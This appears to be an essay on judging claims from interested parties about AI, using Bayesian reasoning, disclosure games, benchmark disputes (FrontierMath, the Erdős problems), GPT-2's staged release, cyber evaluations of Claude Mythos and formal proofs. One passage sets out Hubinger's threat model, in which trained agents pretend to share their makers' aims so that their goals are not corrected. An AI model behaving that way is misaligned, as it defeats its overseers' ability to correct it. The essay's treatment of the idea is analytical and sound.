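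- Companies might test equally good drugs but get favourable results for 47% of the useless ones. The likelihood ratio is then only 1.7. A doctor who started at 50% should move to 63% after a favourable result, where an independent trial would have taken her to 80%.

The truth could also be a mixture, or something else, such as trials that accurately report a new drug's success against a weak alternative. The ratio also varies between fields. Bosten and Kleinberg cite a study of nutrition research in which work funded entirely by industry was seven times more likely than work with no industry funding to reach favourable rather than unfavourable conclusions.

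Even a perfect figure from medicine would be hard to apply to warnings about AI. A drug company wants people to think its product works and is safe. If AI companies behaved the same way, they would exaggerate what their systems can do and understate the danger. The medical evidence therefore supports some suspicion of capability claims, but it doesn't support the idea that developers inflate risk claims.

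### Hubinger's figure of more than 10%

Hubinger's statement that AI has a greater than 10% chance of killing all humans within the next decade is a good test of the method, because nobody can check it now. Its value as a forecast depends only on the evidence he has seen and how well he judges it. So it makes sense to ask whether the evidence inside Anthropic would lead a careful person to a figure above 10%.

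It is unclear whether his stake gave him a reason to write the post or a reason not to. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) noted that people widely took it for either a blunder or calculated fear marketing. If it was marketing, he would have had a reason to write it whatever the evidence. But The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher’s Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* suggested that it might complicate the company's share offering, which would make it more like the rival's concession. His job is a better reason for caution than his stake. A company is unlikely to choose someone who thinks alignment is a minor problem to lead its alignment science, so anyone in that job might well say something similar.

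Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that the inside evidence justifies putting the risk of extinction above 10%. She would put the risk at 15% if it does and at 1% if it doesn't, so her overall estimate before reading Hubinger's post is 3.8%. She thinks he would make his statement in 90% of the cases where the evidence supports it and, given his job, in 60% of the cases where it doesn't. After reading the post, she should raise her estimate to 4.8%. If she trusts him more and lowers the 60% to 30%, she should raise it to 7%. Other readers will choose different numbers, but with any similar to these, they should worry somewhat more on his word alone without adopting his figure.

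She should change her mind even less if she already knew his views. Hubinger's *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, had described him as very worried months before the argument about Coxon began. In September, someone who had read it learned little more about his opinion than a date and a rough number, and should not count the same testimony twice.

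The agreement of Hubinger's colleagues is weaker evidence than it seems. Samuel Marks, who supported him publicly, is one of the nineteen people Hubinger thanked for comments and discussion on the earlier document. Coxon told Mills that he had nothing left to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", which makes him a useful witness to what people at the company believe. But he was reporting the opinion of much the same circle, so his account is better evidence that Hubinger is sincere than that Hubinger is right.

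Other experts' estimates are another reason not to rely on the exact number. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists estimates of the probability of catastrophe from 10% to 99.99%, the highest from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, while LeCun considers catastrophe much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Hinton, whose own estimate is 10% to 20%, said that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess". When people with access to much of the same research disagree this widely, each estimate must depend heavily on who gives it.

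Hubinger's reasoning could bring a reader to 10%. He thinks current models are pretty well aligned, and expects the difficulty to come later. People can correct a system while they understand its work well enough to spot mistakes, but they lose that ability once it is much cleverer than they are. The danger that worries him most starts with companies training AI on long real-world tasks, such as running a business, which they will do because the results are valuable. Such tasks reward gathering money and influence. Enough of this training would produce agents with lasting goals of their own, and most such agents would pretend to share their makers' aims so that nobody changed their goals. Training would then no longer correct them, since they would already be behaving as it required.

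In early 2024 he estimated a 20% to 25% chance that this danger would prove catastrophic. He put two other dangers at 10% to 15% and 5% to 10%. By late 2025 he had cut the last estimate to between 1% and 5%, because larger models had not developed the problem. Someone determined to raise the alarm regardless of the evidence would have had little reason to lower it, so the revision is modest evidence that his estimates respond to what he sees.

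A reader can dispute any of these steps without knowing who pays Hubinger. She might doubt that long training produces lasting goals. He admitted that this had barely been tested by then, because companies had done so little long training. She might also notice that the argument doesn't fully support his claim in September. He explains how an AI could come to have dangerous aims and hide them, but not how it would kill every human being or why it would do so within ten years.

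## When evidence can be judged apart from the person who presents it

Hubinger's argument that long training could give AI lasting goals would be just as strong if one of Anthropic's critics had written it. But outsiders can't retrace how he reached his figure of 10%, so readers have to consider who is giving it.

Suppose a firm that sells calculators will make money if people believe its claim that 8,051 is not a prime number. A reader who can't check the claim herself may reasonably wonder about the firm's motives. But if the firm adds that 8,051 is 83 × 97, she can multiply the two numbers and no longer needs to consider who made the claim.

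Let *H* be the claim, *E* the evidence and *S* the fact that an interested party presented it. The evidence *screens off* its presenter when

P(H | E, S) = P(H | E)

Someone who has examined a piece of evidence gives the claim the same probability whether or not she knows who presented the evidence. This is true exactly when, given the evidence, the interested party is just as likely to present it if the claim is false as if it is true.

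Eliezer Yudkowsky applied this idea to experts in his 2007 essay *Argument Screens Off Authority*. He imagines a sprinkler that runs for a tenth of the night and makes the pavement slippery for 90% of the time it is on. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9%. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is on should say 90%, whether or not she also knows that it is night. Yudkowsky thinks authority works the same way. True claims tend to have good arguments behind them, and those arguments convince experts. An expert's belief is therefore evidence that good arguments exist, but a listener who already has those arguments no longer needs that evidence.

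In another of his examples, a famous geologist and a fourteen-year-old delinquent each make a surprising statement about rocks. A listener with only their word to go on might give the geologist's statement a 90% chance of being true and the boy's 10%. If both then make equally good technical cases, and their references check out, the difference should almost disappear. A small difference should remain because the geologist is more likely to know of any evidence on the other side, and judging some of the steps may take decades of experience.

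The listener also has to be able to follow the argument. Most people can judge Hubinger's premise that running a business rewards gathering money and influence, but far fewer can judge whether training on such work would give a neural network lasting goals. Those who can't must rely partly on his expertise for that step, so they have some reason to care about his stake.

### Invented results and missing conditions

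Screening off works only if the reader has the evidence itself. When a company announces a test score, she has only the company's testimony, and the company could have made the score up. An outsider can solve this problem by repeating the test on the same system. More detail from the company doesn't solve it, because anyone willing to invent a score can also invent a table of results.

A true result can also mislead if the company leaves out how it got it. A carmaker might truthfully report that a car travelled 100 kilometres on three litres of petrol without mentioning that the road ran downhill. Similarly, an AI model's score depends on how long the model could work on each question, how many attempts it had and what *scaffold*, or supporting software, its developers built around it. If a laboratory spends far more computing power on a question than any customer would pay for, the score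 may be good evidence of what the model can do at any price, but poor evidence about the product on sale.

### Choosing which results to show

*Selective disclosure* means showing only true evidence but choosing which to show. If an AI system with some ability passes a test of it 80% of the time, and a system without the ability passes by luck 5% of the time, a single pass has a likelihood ratio of 80 ÷ 5, or 16. That would raise a reader's confidence that the system has the ability from 5% to 46%.

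Now suppose the developer ran the test twenty times and planned to publish a pass if it got one. The chance that a system without the ability passes at least once is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, while a system with the ability is almost certain to pass at least once. The likelihood ratio falls to about 1.6, so the reader should raise her probability that the system has the ability only from 5% to 8%. If she could see all twenty runs and only one was a pass, she could practically rule the ability out, since a system that had it would pass about sixteen times.

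The damage from selective reporting depends on how often a false claim would pass the test. If the false-positive rate were one in a million, the developer could pick the best of twenty runs and the likelihood ratio would still be about 50,000. A mathematical proof is an extreme case, because a false statement has no valid proof. Someone who has checked a proof can ignore a thousand failed attempts its author threw away. But those failures matter a great deal if the author also claims that the system *usually* finds such proofs.

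Yudkowsky's *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007) gives the example of a coin that lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, with both equally likely at the start. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. Yudkowsky says the chance that the coin is biased toward heads could now be almost anything, depending on how the speaker chose what to report. The table works out this chance for three ways of choosing, with the listener hearing exactly the same words each time.

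| The speaker's rule | Chance that the coin favours heads |
|---|---|
| Report flips 4, 6 and 9, however they land | 89% |
| Report three heads chosen at random, if there are at least three | 59% |
| Report every head | 6% |

Under the last rule, the listener can work out that the other seven flips were tails. Under the second rule, she learns little, because even a coin that favours tails produces at least three heads in ten flips about 70% of the time.

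Yudkowsky also describes a "clever arguer" hired to sell a box that may contain a diamond. He can't lie, but he chooses which signs of a diamond to mention. In a comment below the essay, Yudkowsky explains that a listener's confidence should rise with each sign and then drop sharply when the arguer stops talking, because she now knows he has no more to offer. A company's announcement of a new model is similar, except that readers can see its length at once.

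People can misuse this idea to dismiss any evidence they dislike. Yudkowsky warns that someone who has followed a dispute closely probably already knows her own side's best arguments. She has no reason to assume there are more just because an opponent didn't mention any, so a fact that hurts her side still counts. A critic who has studied AI for years can't dismiss the attack on Hugging Face just because people with something to sell keep mentioning it. A newcomer who has heard only one side has much better reason to withhold judgment.

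### What a company's silence means

In the cheap-talk model, the expert could say whatever he liked. Economists have also studied *disclosure games*, in which an interested party can hide evidence but can't falsify it. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that hiding evidence may achieve very little.

Suppose that every developer has a certified score between 0 and 100, with all scores equally likely, and wants buyers to think as well of its model as possible. The argument runs as follows:

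1. If buyers assume that a silent developer has an average score of 50, every developer above 50 will publish.
2. The silent ones now score between 0 and 50, so buyers should assume 25.
3. Every developer above 25 will then publish, and buyers should assume 12.5.
4. This continues until only a developer with a score of zero has no reason to publish.

Economists call this *unravelling*. It depends on buyers knowing that the developer has a score. If some developers never took the test, those with bad results can hide among them. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) gives a formula for how far disclosure goes in that case. If half of the developers have a score, those scoring above 41 publish. If 90% have one, the cut-off falls to 24.

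A missing test score is stronger evidence of a poor result when the company is likely to have run the test. Standard tests of coding or mathematics are cheap compared with training a model, so the company has probably run them. If its announcement leaves out a well-known test on which all its competitors report scores, the result was probably disappointing. A reader can infer much less from a missing score on an obscure test, which the company may never have run.

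Whether developers publish their scores also depends on the other consequences of publishing or hiding them. Publishing may require legal review or reveal trade secrets, while hiding can lead to fines or disgrace. Kartik and colleagues give the example of Honda, which American regulators fined $70 million in 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims. Suppose again that half of the developers have a score. If publishing harms a developer as much as losing ten points in buyers' estimation, only those scoring above 52 will publish. If hiding does that much harm instead, all those scoring above 32 will publish. The duty to report serious incidents under California's SB 53 makes hiding more expensive.

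### When rivals bring out the evidence

Courts rely on opposed parties. The prosecution and the defence each have a reason to present whatever the other leaves out, so the jury should hear everything important even though neither side is impartial.

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) tests this idea with a model of verifiable evidence. In the model, a sophisticated listener who knows what evidence could exist and what each party wants may not need competition between the parties, because she can draw the right conclusion from what they withhold. For a naive or poorly informed listener, competition is not generally enough. It helps most when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, because she then needs less knowledge and sophistication.

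Two parties with the same interest give a reader much less protection against one-sided evidence than two with opposing interests. AI developers and many safety advocates both gain if people think AI is extremely capable. A demonstration that the newest agent can't book a train ticket would help neither group, so neither has much reason to publicise it. Their agreement that AI is powerful is therefore weaker evidence than a concession from a sceptic, who would gladly have published the failure.

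The interests of developers and advocates conflict more over control. A developer wants customers to believe its safeguards work, while advocates gain attention by showing that they don't. Readers who hear from both are therefore more likely to learn about broken safeguards than about agents that are simply incompetent.

Kartik and colleagues consider several interested parties who may each have separate evidence, whereas earlier models mostly gave them all the same information. If publishing and hiding are both free, each party discloses exactly what it would have disclosed alone, and the listener benefits from hearing more of them. If hiding is costly, each additional party also leads the others to disclose more. But if publishing is costly, an additional party leads the others to disclose less, and the listener can end up worse off, even when the parties have opposite interests.

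This happens because each party expects the others' evidence to move the listener, on average, towards what that party privately believes. Suppose publishing costs a developer money and is only just worthwhile. The developer knows that its model is better than people would infer from its silence, so if other testers are likely to correct that impression, it can save its money. A developer that is penalised for hiding evidence has less to gain by keeping quiet, because its evidence is worse than its silence suggests and the others will probably expose it.

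On this account, a government that only invites more companies and campaigners to testify may learn little more. It can expect to learn more if it also punishes witnesses who conceal evidence.

### What makes a check independent

An *independent check* is a test whose result the claimant can't choose, alter or withhold. A check's independence depends on who pays for it, who grants access to the system, who chooses the test and its conditions, and who decides whether to publish the result.

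Money is the most obvious of these but may not be the most important. In July 2025 xAI paid Epoch AI, a Coefficient Giving grantee, to test its model Grok 4. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* states that Epoch signed no confidentiality agreement and publishes all results. Epoch published Grok 4's score of 2% on the hardest mathematics problems. Connection faults affected 8 of the 48 problems and were generally counted as failures, so the score may have been slightly unfair to xAI.

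That is reassuring about one test, but Epoch AI has a business interest in future ones. *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* promises full editorial control and also invites other developers to buy evaluations. An evaluator that wants repeat customers has some of the same incentives as an analyst whose bank wants a company's business. The promise to publish everything is the best protection, because a customer who dislikes the result can't suppress it.

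Refusing the companies' money removes that incentive. METR takes no money from AI companies, and Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the government. But both still need a company's cooperation to examine a model before its release, and an evaluator who expects to ask for the next model has a reason not to antagonize the company. Anyone can test a model without permission once it is released, but by then the company has already made its announcement.

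The choice of test matters because a company could agree to outside testing only on subjects where it expects to do well. The test conditions matter as much, and Epoch publishes its prompt, its code and the limit on how much text a model may produce while working on a problem. It also keeps a public list of changes, so anyone can see that it raised that limit tenfold in November 2025.

### FrontierMath and o3

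Epoch's best-known test, FrontierMath, shows what can go wrong when the party making a claim helps check it. Epoch introduced the test in November 2024 as a set of original, unpublished mathematics problems for AI. More than 60 mathematicians contributed, and the leading models solved fewer than 2% of the problems. The famous mathematician Terence Tao thought the hardest ones might remain beyond AI for several years.

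The public did not yet know that OpenAI had commissioned the work. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later set out the terms. OpenAI paid for and owned 300 problems, and had access to them and their solutions. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems and answers with anyone else. It also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement, which it requested before the November announcement and received shortly before OpenAI presented a new model, o3, on 20 December.

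At that presentation, OpenAI said that o3 had solved more than 25% of the problems. OpenAI had run the test itself, on problems it owned and had the answers to. This doesn't mean that it cheated, but readers had to take OpenAI's word for the result, because the problems were secret and the model wasn't yet available. Until that day, they also hadn't known to ask about OpenAI's connection with the test.

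A contractor then complained online that many of the mathematicians had not known either. Fortune (2025) reported that Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised and said the contract had prevented earlier disclosure. The contract explains only part of the failure because, by Epoch's own account, it allowed Epoch to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work, and Epoch hadn't done so consistently.

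Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had agreed, though only orally, not to train its models on the problems, and that Epoch could verify results independently with a set hidden from OpenAI. In a fuller statement, however, Epoch said that it was still finalising the set of 50 problems and that OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions.

OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, and Epoch tested it. Epoch's results, which Crouse (2025) dates to 18 April in *OpenAI’s o3*, gave a score of about 10%, less than half of what OpenAI had announced. To explain the gap, Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a more powerful scaffold, given the model more computing time, or tested it on a different selection of problems. OpenAI's score came from a version of the test with 180 problems and Epoch's from one with 290. A difference of 15 percentage points on sets that large is too large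 to be due to chance.

OpenAI seems to have disclosed the test conditions incompletely rather than fabricated the result. The 25% score was probably a fair measurement, but of a version that customers couldn't buy. Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, had said in December that the score came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", according to BusinessGhana, and OpenAI had also published a lower figure. A careful listener could have noticed the qualification, but couldn't have known how much computing power it covered or that the version on sale would do so much worse.

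### Whether OpenAI's access raised its scores

If OpenAI's models had learned the answers, they should do better on problems whose solutions OpenAI had than on those Epoch held back. Epoch has published this comparison for two later models, in *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Tier 4 is a harder set of problems that Epoch added in July 2025.

| Model | Problems | Solved, OpenAI had the solutions | Solved, Epoch held them back |
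|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

On Tier 4, both models did better on the problems OpenAI had never seen, the opposite of what cheating would produce. On the other tiers, GPT-5.4 Pro did somewhat better on the problems for which OpenAI had the solutions, but Epoch found that neither this difference nor the model's Tier 4 difference was statistically significant. The groups are small, with only 20 hidden problems in Tier 4, and the hidden problems may have been easier. A stronger test would check whether models from other companies, which had no access to either group, show the same pattern.

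These figures can't rule out a subtler advantage. A company that owns a good test can run it every week and keep whichever training methods raise the score, without training on the questions. Much of the improvement would be real, but the company's competitors would not have had the same help.

Ownership also limited who could check the problems for mistakes. In June 2026 Epoch released a second version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. It corrected 135 and removed 12, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Before that, a model could lose marks for a right answer, so the old scores were less exact than they looked.

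*AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site 量子位 (QbitAI), reports that OpenAI helped bring this to light when it found more errors than expected during its own testing. An AI company has more reason to report errors that lower its score than errors that raise it. Epoch was therefore right to run its own audit, in which two AI models, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, flagged suspicious problems and mathematicians checked each problem.

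### The fall of Tier 4

When Epoch introduced Tier 4, the best score was about 5%, and Epoch wrote that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades. Fourteen months later, in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch declared the tier *saturated*, meaning that the best models now score too well on it for the results to tell them apart.

That verdict means that at least one model has solved each problem at some time. Astra's own score was 97.6%, or 40 of the 41 unpublished problems in the corrected set, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds it up to 98%. The score came from OpenAI and the verdict from Epoch, so readers don't have to rely only on the seller's word for the result. Jay Pantone of Marquette University, who wrote the last problem, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts but that Astra's solution was close to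 his own.

Anyone who still suspects that OpenAI's exclusive access explains the result has to account for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which reached 90.2% on the same tier without that access. A competitor's success is good evidence that AI really got this much better at such problems, whatever one thinks of the original contract.

### Counting the failures

Tier 4 problems have known answers that a computer can check. AI companies have also announced solutions to problems that no person had solved. Tao complained in a 2026 lecture that the companies report their successes but not their failures. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, call such announcements "a numerator without a denominator" and add that companies often leave out the cost, the number of attempts and how much human mathematicians helped.

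Their remedy was to choose the problems first and report every result. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, picked 68 difficult and important problems from the hundreds that Paul Erdős left unsolved. Each AI model got one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and had to produce a proof or disproof that a computer could verify. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved two problems and the other four models solved none.

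Epoch then gave Astra more attempts and larger budgets, which raised its total to five solved problems and the computing cost from roughly $20,000 to more than $220,000. Epoch kept these results separate from the official score and listed how often each solution had worked. Astra disproved one conjecture in all six of its attempts, but it proved each of two others in only a third of its attempts. An announcement that AI had solved five important Erdős problems would have been true and remarkable, but its readers would not have guessed that the same model had failed to solve 63 others.

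In September 2026, an enthusiast could truthfully cite Astra's score of 98% on Epoch's hardest set of problems with known answers, and a sceptic could truthfully cite its score of 3% on Epoch's list of unsolved ones. Both numbers come from careful tests, but either could mislead someone who heard it alone. The 3% score is also a harsh measure of mathematical ability, because the model had to translate its proof into computer code within the same $300 budget. For one earlier result, an 18-page proof became 1.2 million lines of code.

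In October 2026, OpenAI released work on 372 open problems and said that it had tried about 4,000. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) note in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved, or about 6% of all the problems it tried. They call the overall rate insanely impressive, though it is far below the 45% in an earlier OpenAI announcement. Disclosing a lower rate makes the new figure more believable, since a company interested only in looking good could have published the 372 and not mentioned the rest. But OpenAI released its prompts for only ten of the results. For the others, outsiders can check the mathematics but can't tell how much the people who wrote the prompts contributed to the answers.

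## What happened when claims of unprecedented AI were checked

Between 2019 and 2026, people outside the AI companies checked several of the boldest claims about AI. They usually found that the systems could do roughly what their makers said. The makers were more often wrong in their other claims about the results, such as how long a problem had been unsolved or what harm would follow.

### GPT-2 and the harm that did not arrive

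In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any passage a user gave it. OpenAI said it would not release the full version because it feared people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. Many newspapers reported that OpenAI had built an AI too dangerous to release. OpenAI itself described the decision more mildly, as an experiment in responsible disclosure, and published a much smaller version the same day. Dario Amodei and five others wrote the technical paper.

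OpenAI was then a non-profit with no product on sale, so it can't have issued the warning to impress customers. But it did need money. It set up a profit-making arm a month later and accepted $1 billion from Microsoft that July. Academic critics complained that by withholding the model, OpenAI had gained publicity while preventing other researchers from checking whether the publicity was deserved.

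OpenAI was fairly honest about what GPT-2 could do. Its showpiece was a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, which it labelled as the product of ten tries. It also said that GPT-2 wrote reasonable text only about half the time, even on subjects that were common in its training data.

The risk claim took longer to test. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and asked outside researchers to study them. In a Cornell University study, readers rated the credibility of the model's news stories out of 10. The full model scored 6.91, the next largest 6.72 and the one below that 6.07, so withholding the full model kept very little persuasive power from the public. In August two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own copy of the full model, trained with about $50,000 of computing. OpenAI released the original in November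 and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

OpenAI's caution probably doesn't explain the lack of misuse, since for more than two months anybody could download the Brown students' copy, which was about as good as the model OpenAI was holding back. GPT-2 was probably never very dangerous, but OpenAI was right about the kind of harm to expect. In May 2024 it reported that five covert influence operations had used its much better models to write propaganda, though none seemed to have gained much of an audience.

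### Ten Erdős problems that were already solved

Thomas Bloom, who later chose the problems for Epoch's Erdős test, keeps a public list of the questions Paul Erdős posed and marks each as solved or open. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, the mathematician Mark Sellke wrote in October 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then made a claim that anyone with access to a library could check. He announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems, all of them open for decades.

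Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found published papers that already contained the solutions. The Decoder explained that "open" on Bloom's site meant only that he personally did not know of a solution. Weil deleted his post. He had a stake in the claim because he ran the part of OpenAI that was supposed to show AI making discoveries, but the old papers showed the claim was false without any need to discuss his motives.

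Some critics then went too far in the other direction. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had scraped answers off the internet and regurgitated them as its own. But Bloom, who had spent more than two years on the list, said the model had found references he had missed. That is useful work, and Sellke described it accurately. Weil introduced the mistake by changing "listed as open" to "unsolved".

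Others made the same mistake soon afterwards. On Christmas morning, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted what he believed was the first solution to an Erdős problem found entirely by a language model. A few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in 1977, as Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) recounts. In January a team led by Google DeepMind used AI to go through 700 of the conjectures that Bloom listed as open. It solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine others.

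But new solutions were also arriving. On 4 January 2026 Barreto and his friend Liam Price used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Problem 728, and this time nobody could find an earlier proof. In May a second DeepMind team reported that its best agent had solved nine of 353 open problems for a few hundred dollars each. The most important result came on 20 May, when an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that most mathematicians had believed. The conjecture dated from 1946 and concerned how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart.

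OpenAI published the disproof with a paper in which nine leading mathematicians discussed it. One of them, Timothy Gowers of Cambridge, wrote that he would have recommended the disproof to one of the field's best journals "without any hesitation". Endorsements that a company publishes itself deserve some caution, but within weeks other mathematicians gave better evidence by improving on the result and using related techniques to settle another old question. They could hardly have done so if the argument had been wrong.

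OpenAI exaggerated its mathematical achievements in October 2025, and Weil's post was a good reason to trust the company's word less. Assuming that its next announcement was also empty would have been a serious mistake. The disproof of May 2026 did not depend on OpenAI's word.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Mathematicians can read a proof, but the public has to take much more on trust when a company withholds a model because of what it can do. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said the model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave the model only to selected companies and software projects, so that they could fix such flaws before attackers found them.

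Two weeks later Sam Altman accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing". Axios' *Anthropic's growing pains mount ahead of OpenAI showdown* reports that both companies were preparing share offerings, and that Anthropic's might have valued it at nearly $800 billion. OpenAI was also courting Anthropic's dissatisfied customers, and its chief revenue officer had alleged in a leaked memo that Anthropic overstated its annual revenue by billions. Altman therefore had a commercial interest in his accusation being believed, just as Anthropic had one in its own announcement.

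Anthropic was short of computing power at the time, and customers were running into limits and outages. That may have been another reason not to offer its largest model to everybody, whatever the model could do.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had early access to the model. Stephenson Harwood, a law firm, describes its task as finding out whether Mythos was a real step change, and not as judging Anthropic's motives. AISI had put AI models through the same kinds of cyber test since 2023, so Anthropic could not pick a test to suit its product. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the institute reported two main results:

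- In "capture-the-flag" exercises, a model must break into a target to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.
- AISI had also built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would occupy a human expert for about 20 hours. Mythos took over the whole network in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

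No model had completed that simulation before. But three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a long-run success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Mythos failed to finish a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which represents the control systems of an industrial site.

A newer version, which AISI tested in May, took over the first network in six of ten attempts and completed Cooling Tower in three of ten, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). The rise from three to six could be luck, but the success on Cooling Tower was new. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* (2026) adds that AISI had twice revised its estimate of how fast AI's cyberattack capability was growing. In November 2025 it estimated that this capability doubled every eight months, nearly tripling in a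 year. By February it estimated a doubling every 4.7 months, or a nearly sixfold increase in a year. Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both far exceeded even the faster trend.

GPT-5.5's result makes it harder for OpenAI to dismiss the capability as an invention of Anthropic's marketing, and for Anthropic's admirers to treat Mythos as unique.

Simon Willison, an independent software developer, thought that AISI's report supported Anthropic's claims. *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (Willison, 2026) also relays Drew Breunig's observation that the model did better the more money AISI spent running it. If attackers can keep finding flaws by spending more, defenders have to outspend them, and AI companies will sell to the defenders. So Altman may have been right that the warning was good for business, even though the capability was real.

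Anthropic's most striking claim was that Mythos finds unknown flaws in real, well-maintained software. AISI's tests on simulated networks could not check this, but the people who maintain the software could. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said in April that one release fixed 271 vulnerabilities that an early version of Mythos had found. Mozilla had little to gain by admitting to so many flaws in its own product. The developers of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, patched a 27-year-old bug.

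The results were less impressive for curl, a data-transfer tool included in a great many devices. A Mythos scan of its code reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, but curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, and his team accepted only one, which was minor. Stenberg concluded that the hype around the model had been mainly marketing. Other AI tools had already searched curl, so there may have been little left to find. Mozilla's result still stands, but Stenberg's is a good reason not to take the model's own count of confirmed flaws at face value.

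The clearest confirmation came on 28 July, when Anthropic published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which described an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. HAWK was a candidate for an American standard for digital signatures, the codes that prove who sent a message. It was designed to withstand attack by quantum computers and had survived two years of expert review. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each bit doubles the attacker's work, so halving the strength of a 128-bit key cuts the work from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴. Mythos found the attack in 60 hours, working with one researcher, at a cost of about $100,000.

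PostQuantum.com reported that HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. They had more reason than anyone to look for a mistake in the attack, and were among the people best able to find one. Nobody had yet deployed HAWK, so the discovery harmed no users. The discovery does not show how much of the work the human researcher did, or how many other schemes the model attacked without success.

### Proofs that a computer has checked

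OpenAI's October 2026 mathematics release covered 372 problems and included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) calls the conjecture an iconic question about how hard some problems are by nature.

Suppose every border on a map has its own colouring rule, such as "if France is red, Spain must be green", so that each colour on one side permits exactly one colour on the other. If all the rules can be obeyed together, it is easy to find a colouring by picking a colour for one country, following the rules across the map, and starting again with another colour if they clash. This method fails if even a few rules have to be broken, because nobody knows which ones, and following a single bad rule gives the wrong colours to the countries beyond it. The conjecture is that,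 with enough colours, it can be extremely hard to find a colouring that obeys even 1% of the rules, on a map where some colouring obeys 99%. Many results about the limits of approximate answers depended on it.

OpenAI's proof comes with a version in Lean, a language in which every step of an argument is written as computer code. A small program checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, and rejects the whole proof if any step does not. Anyone can run the program, and its result is the same whether the author is a professor, a student or a company that wants to sell shares.

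Someone still has to check that the Lean statement is the one mathematicians care about, but this is much less work than reading the proof. Another result in the release excludes certain values for the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which govern how the prime numbers are spread. Its proof runs to 199 pages, but Leech and colleagues found that the formal statement is nine lines long and uses a standard definition of the function, which leaves little room for trickery.

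Only 42% of the results had a complete Lean version when OpenAI released them. OpenAI withdrew three papers and repaired 14 others almost immediately. Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026) attributes the withdrawals to a sign error. Lean would have rejected the faulty step, though people also make such mistakes in long calculations, and Leech and colleagues regard repairs as normal at the frontier of mathematics.

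A correct proof may still be almost useless to a reader. In *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), written the day after the release, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson said that hardly anyone seemed to have understood any of the proofs yet. He quotes his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked for many years towards proving the Unique Games Conjecture. She found the paper so badly written that nobody could read it without help from an AI, and she found many of its citations irrelevant or confusing. She had reason to be disappointed, but she did not dispute the result and told him there was "a lot for us to learn from the aliens".

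### Who deserves the credit

Lean does not check whether an idea is new. The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture builds what Moshkovitz called a completely new and bizarre code. The result on the zeta function is at least as famous, but according to the paper, it mainly makes two existing methods work together. Both results are true and important, but only people who know the earlier literature can tell how original each one is.

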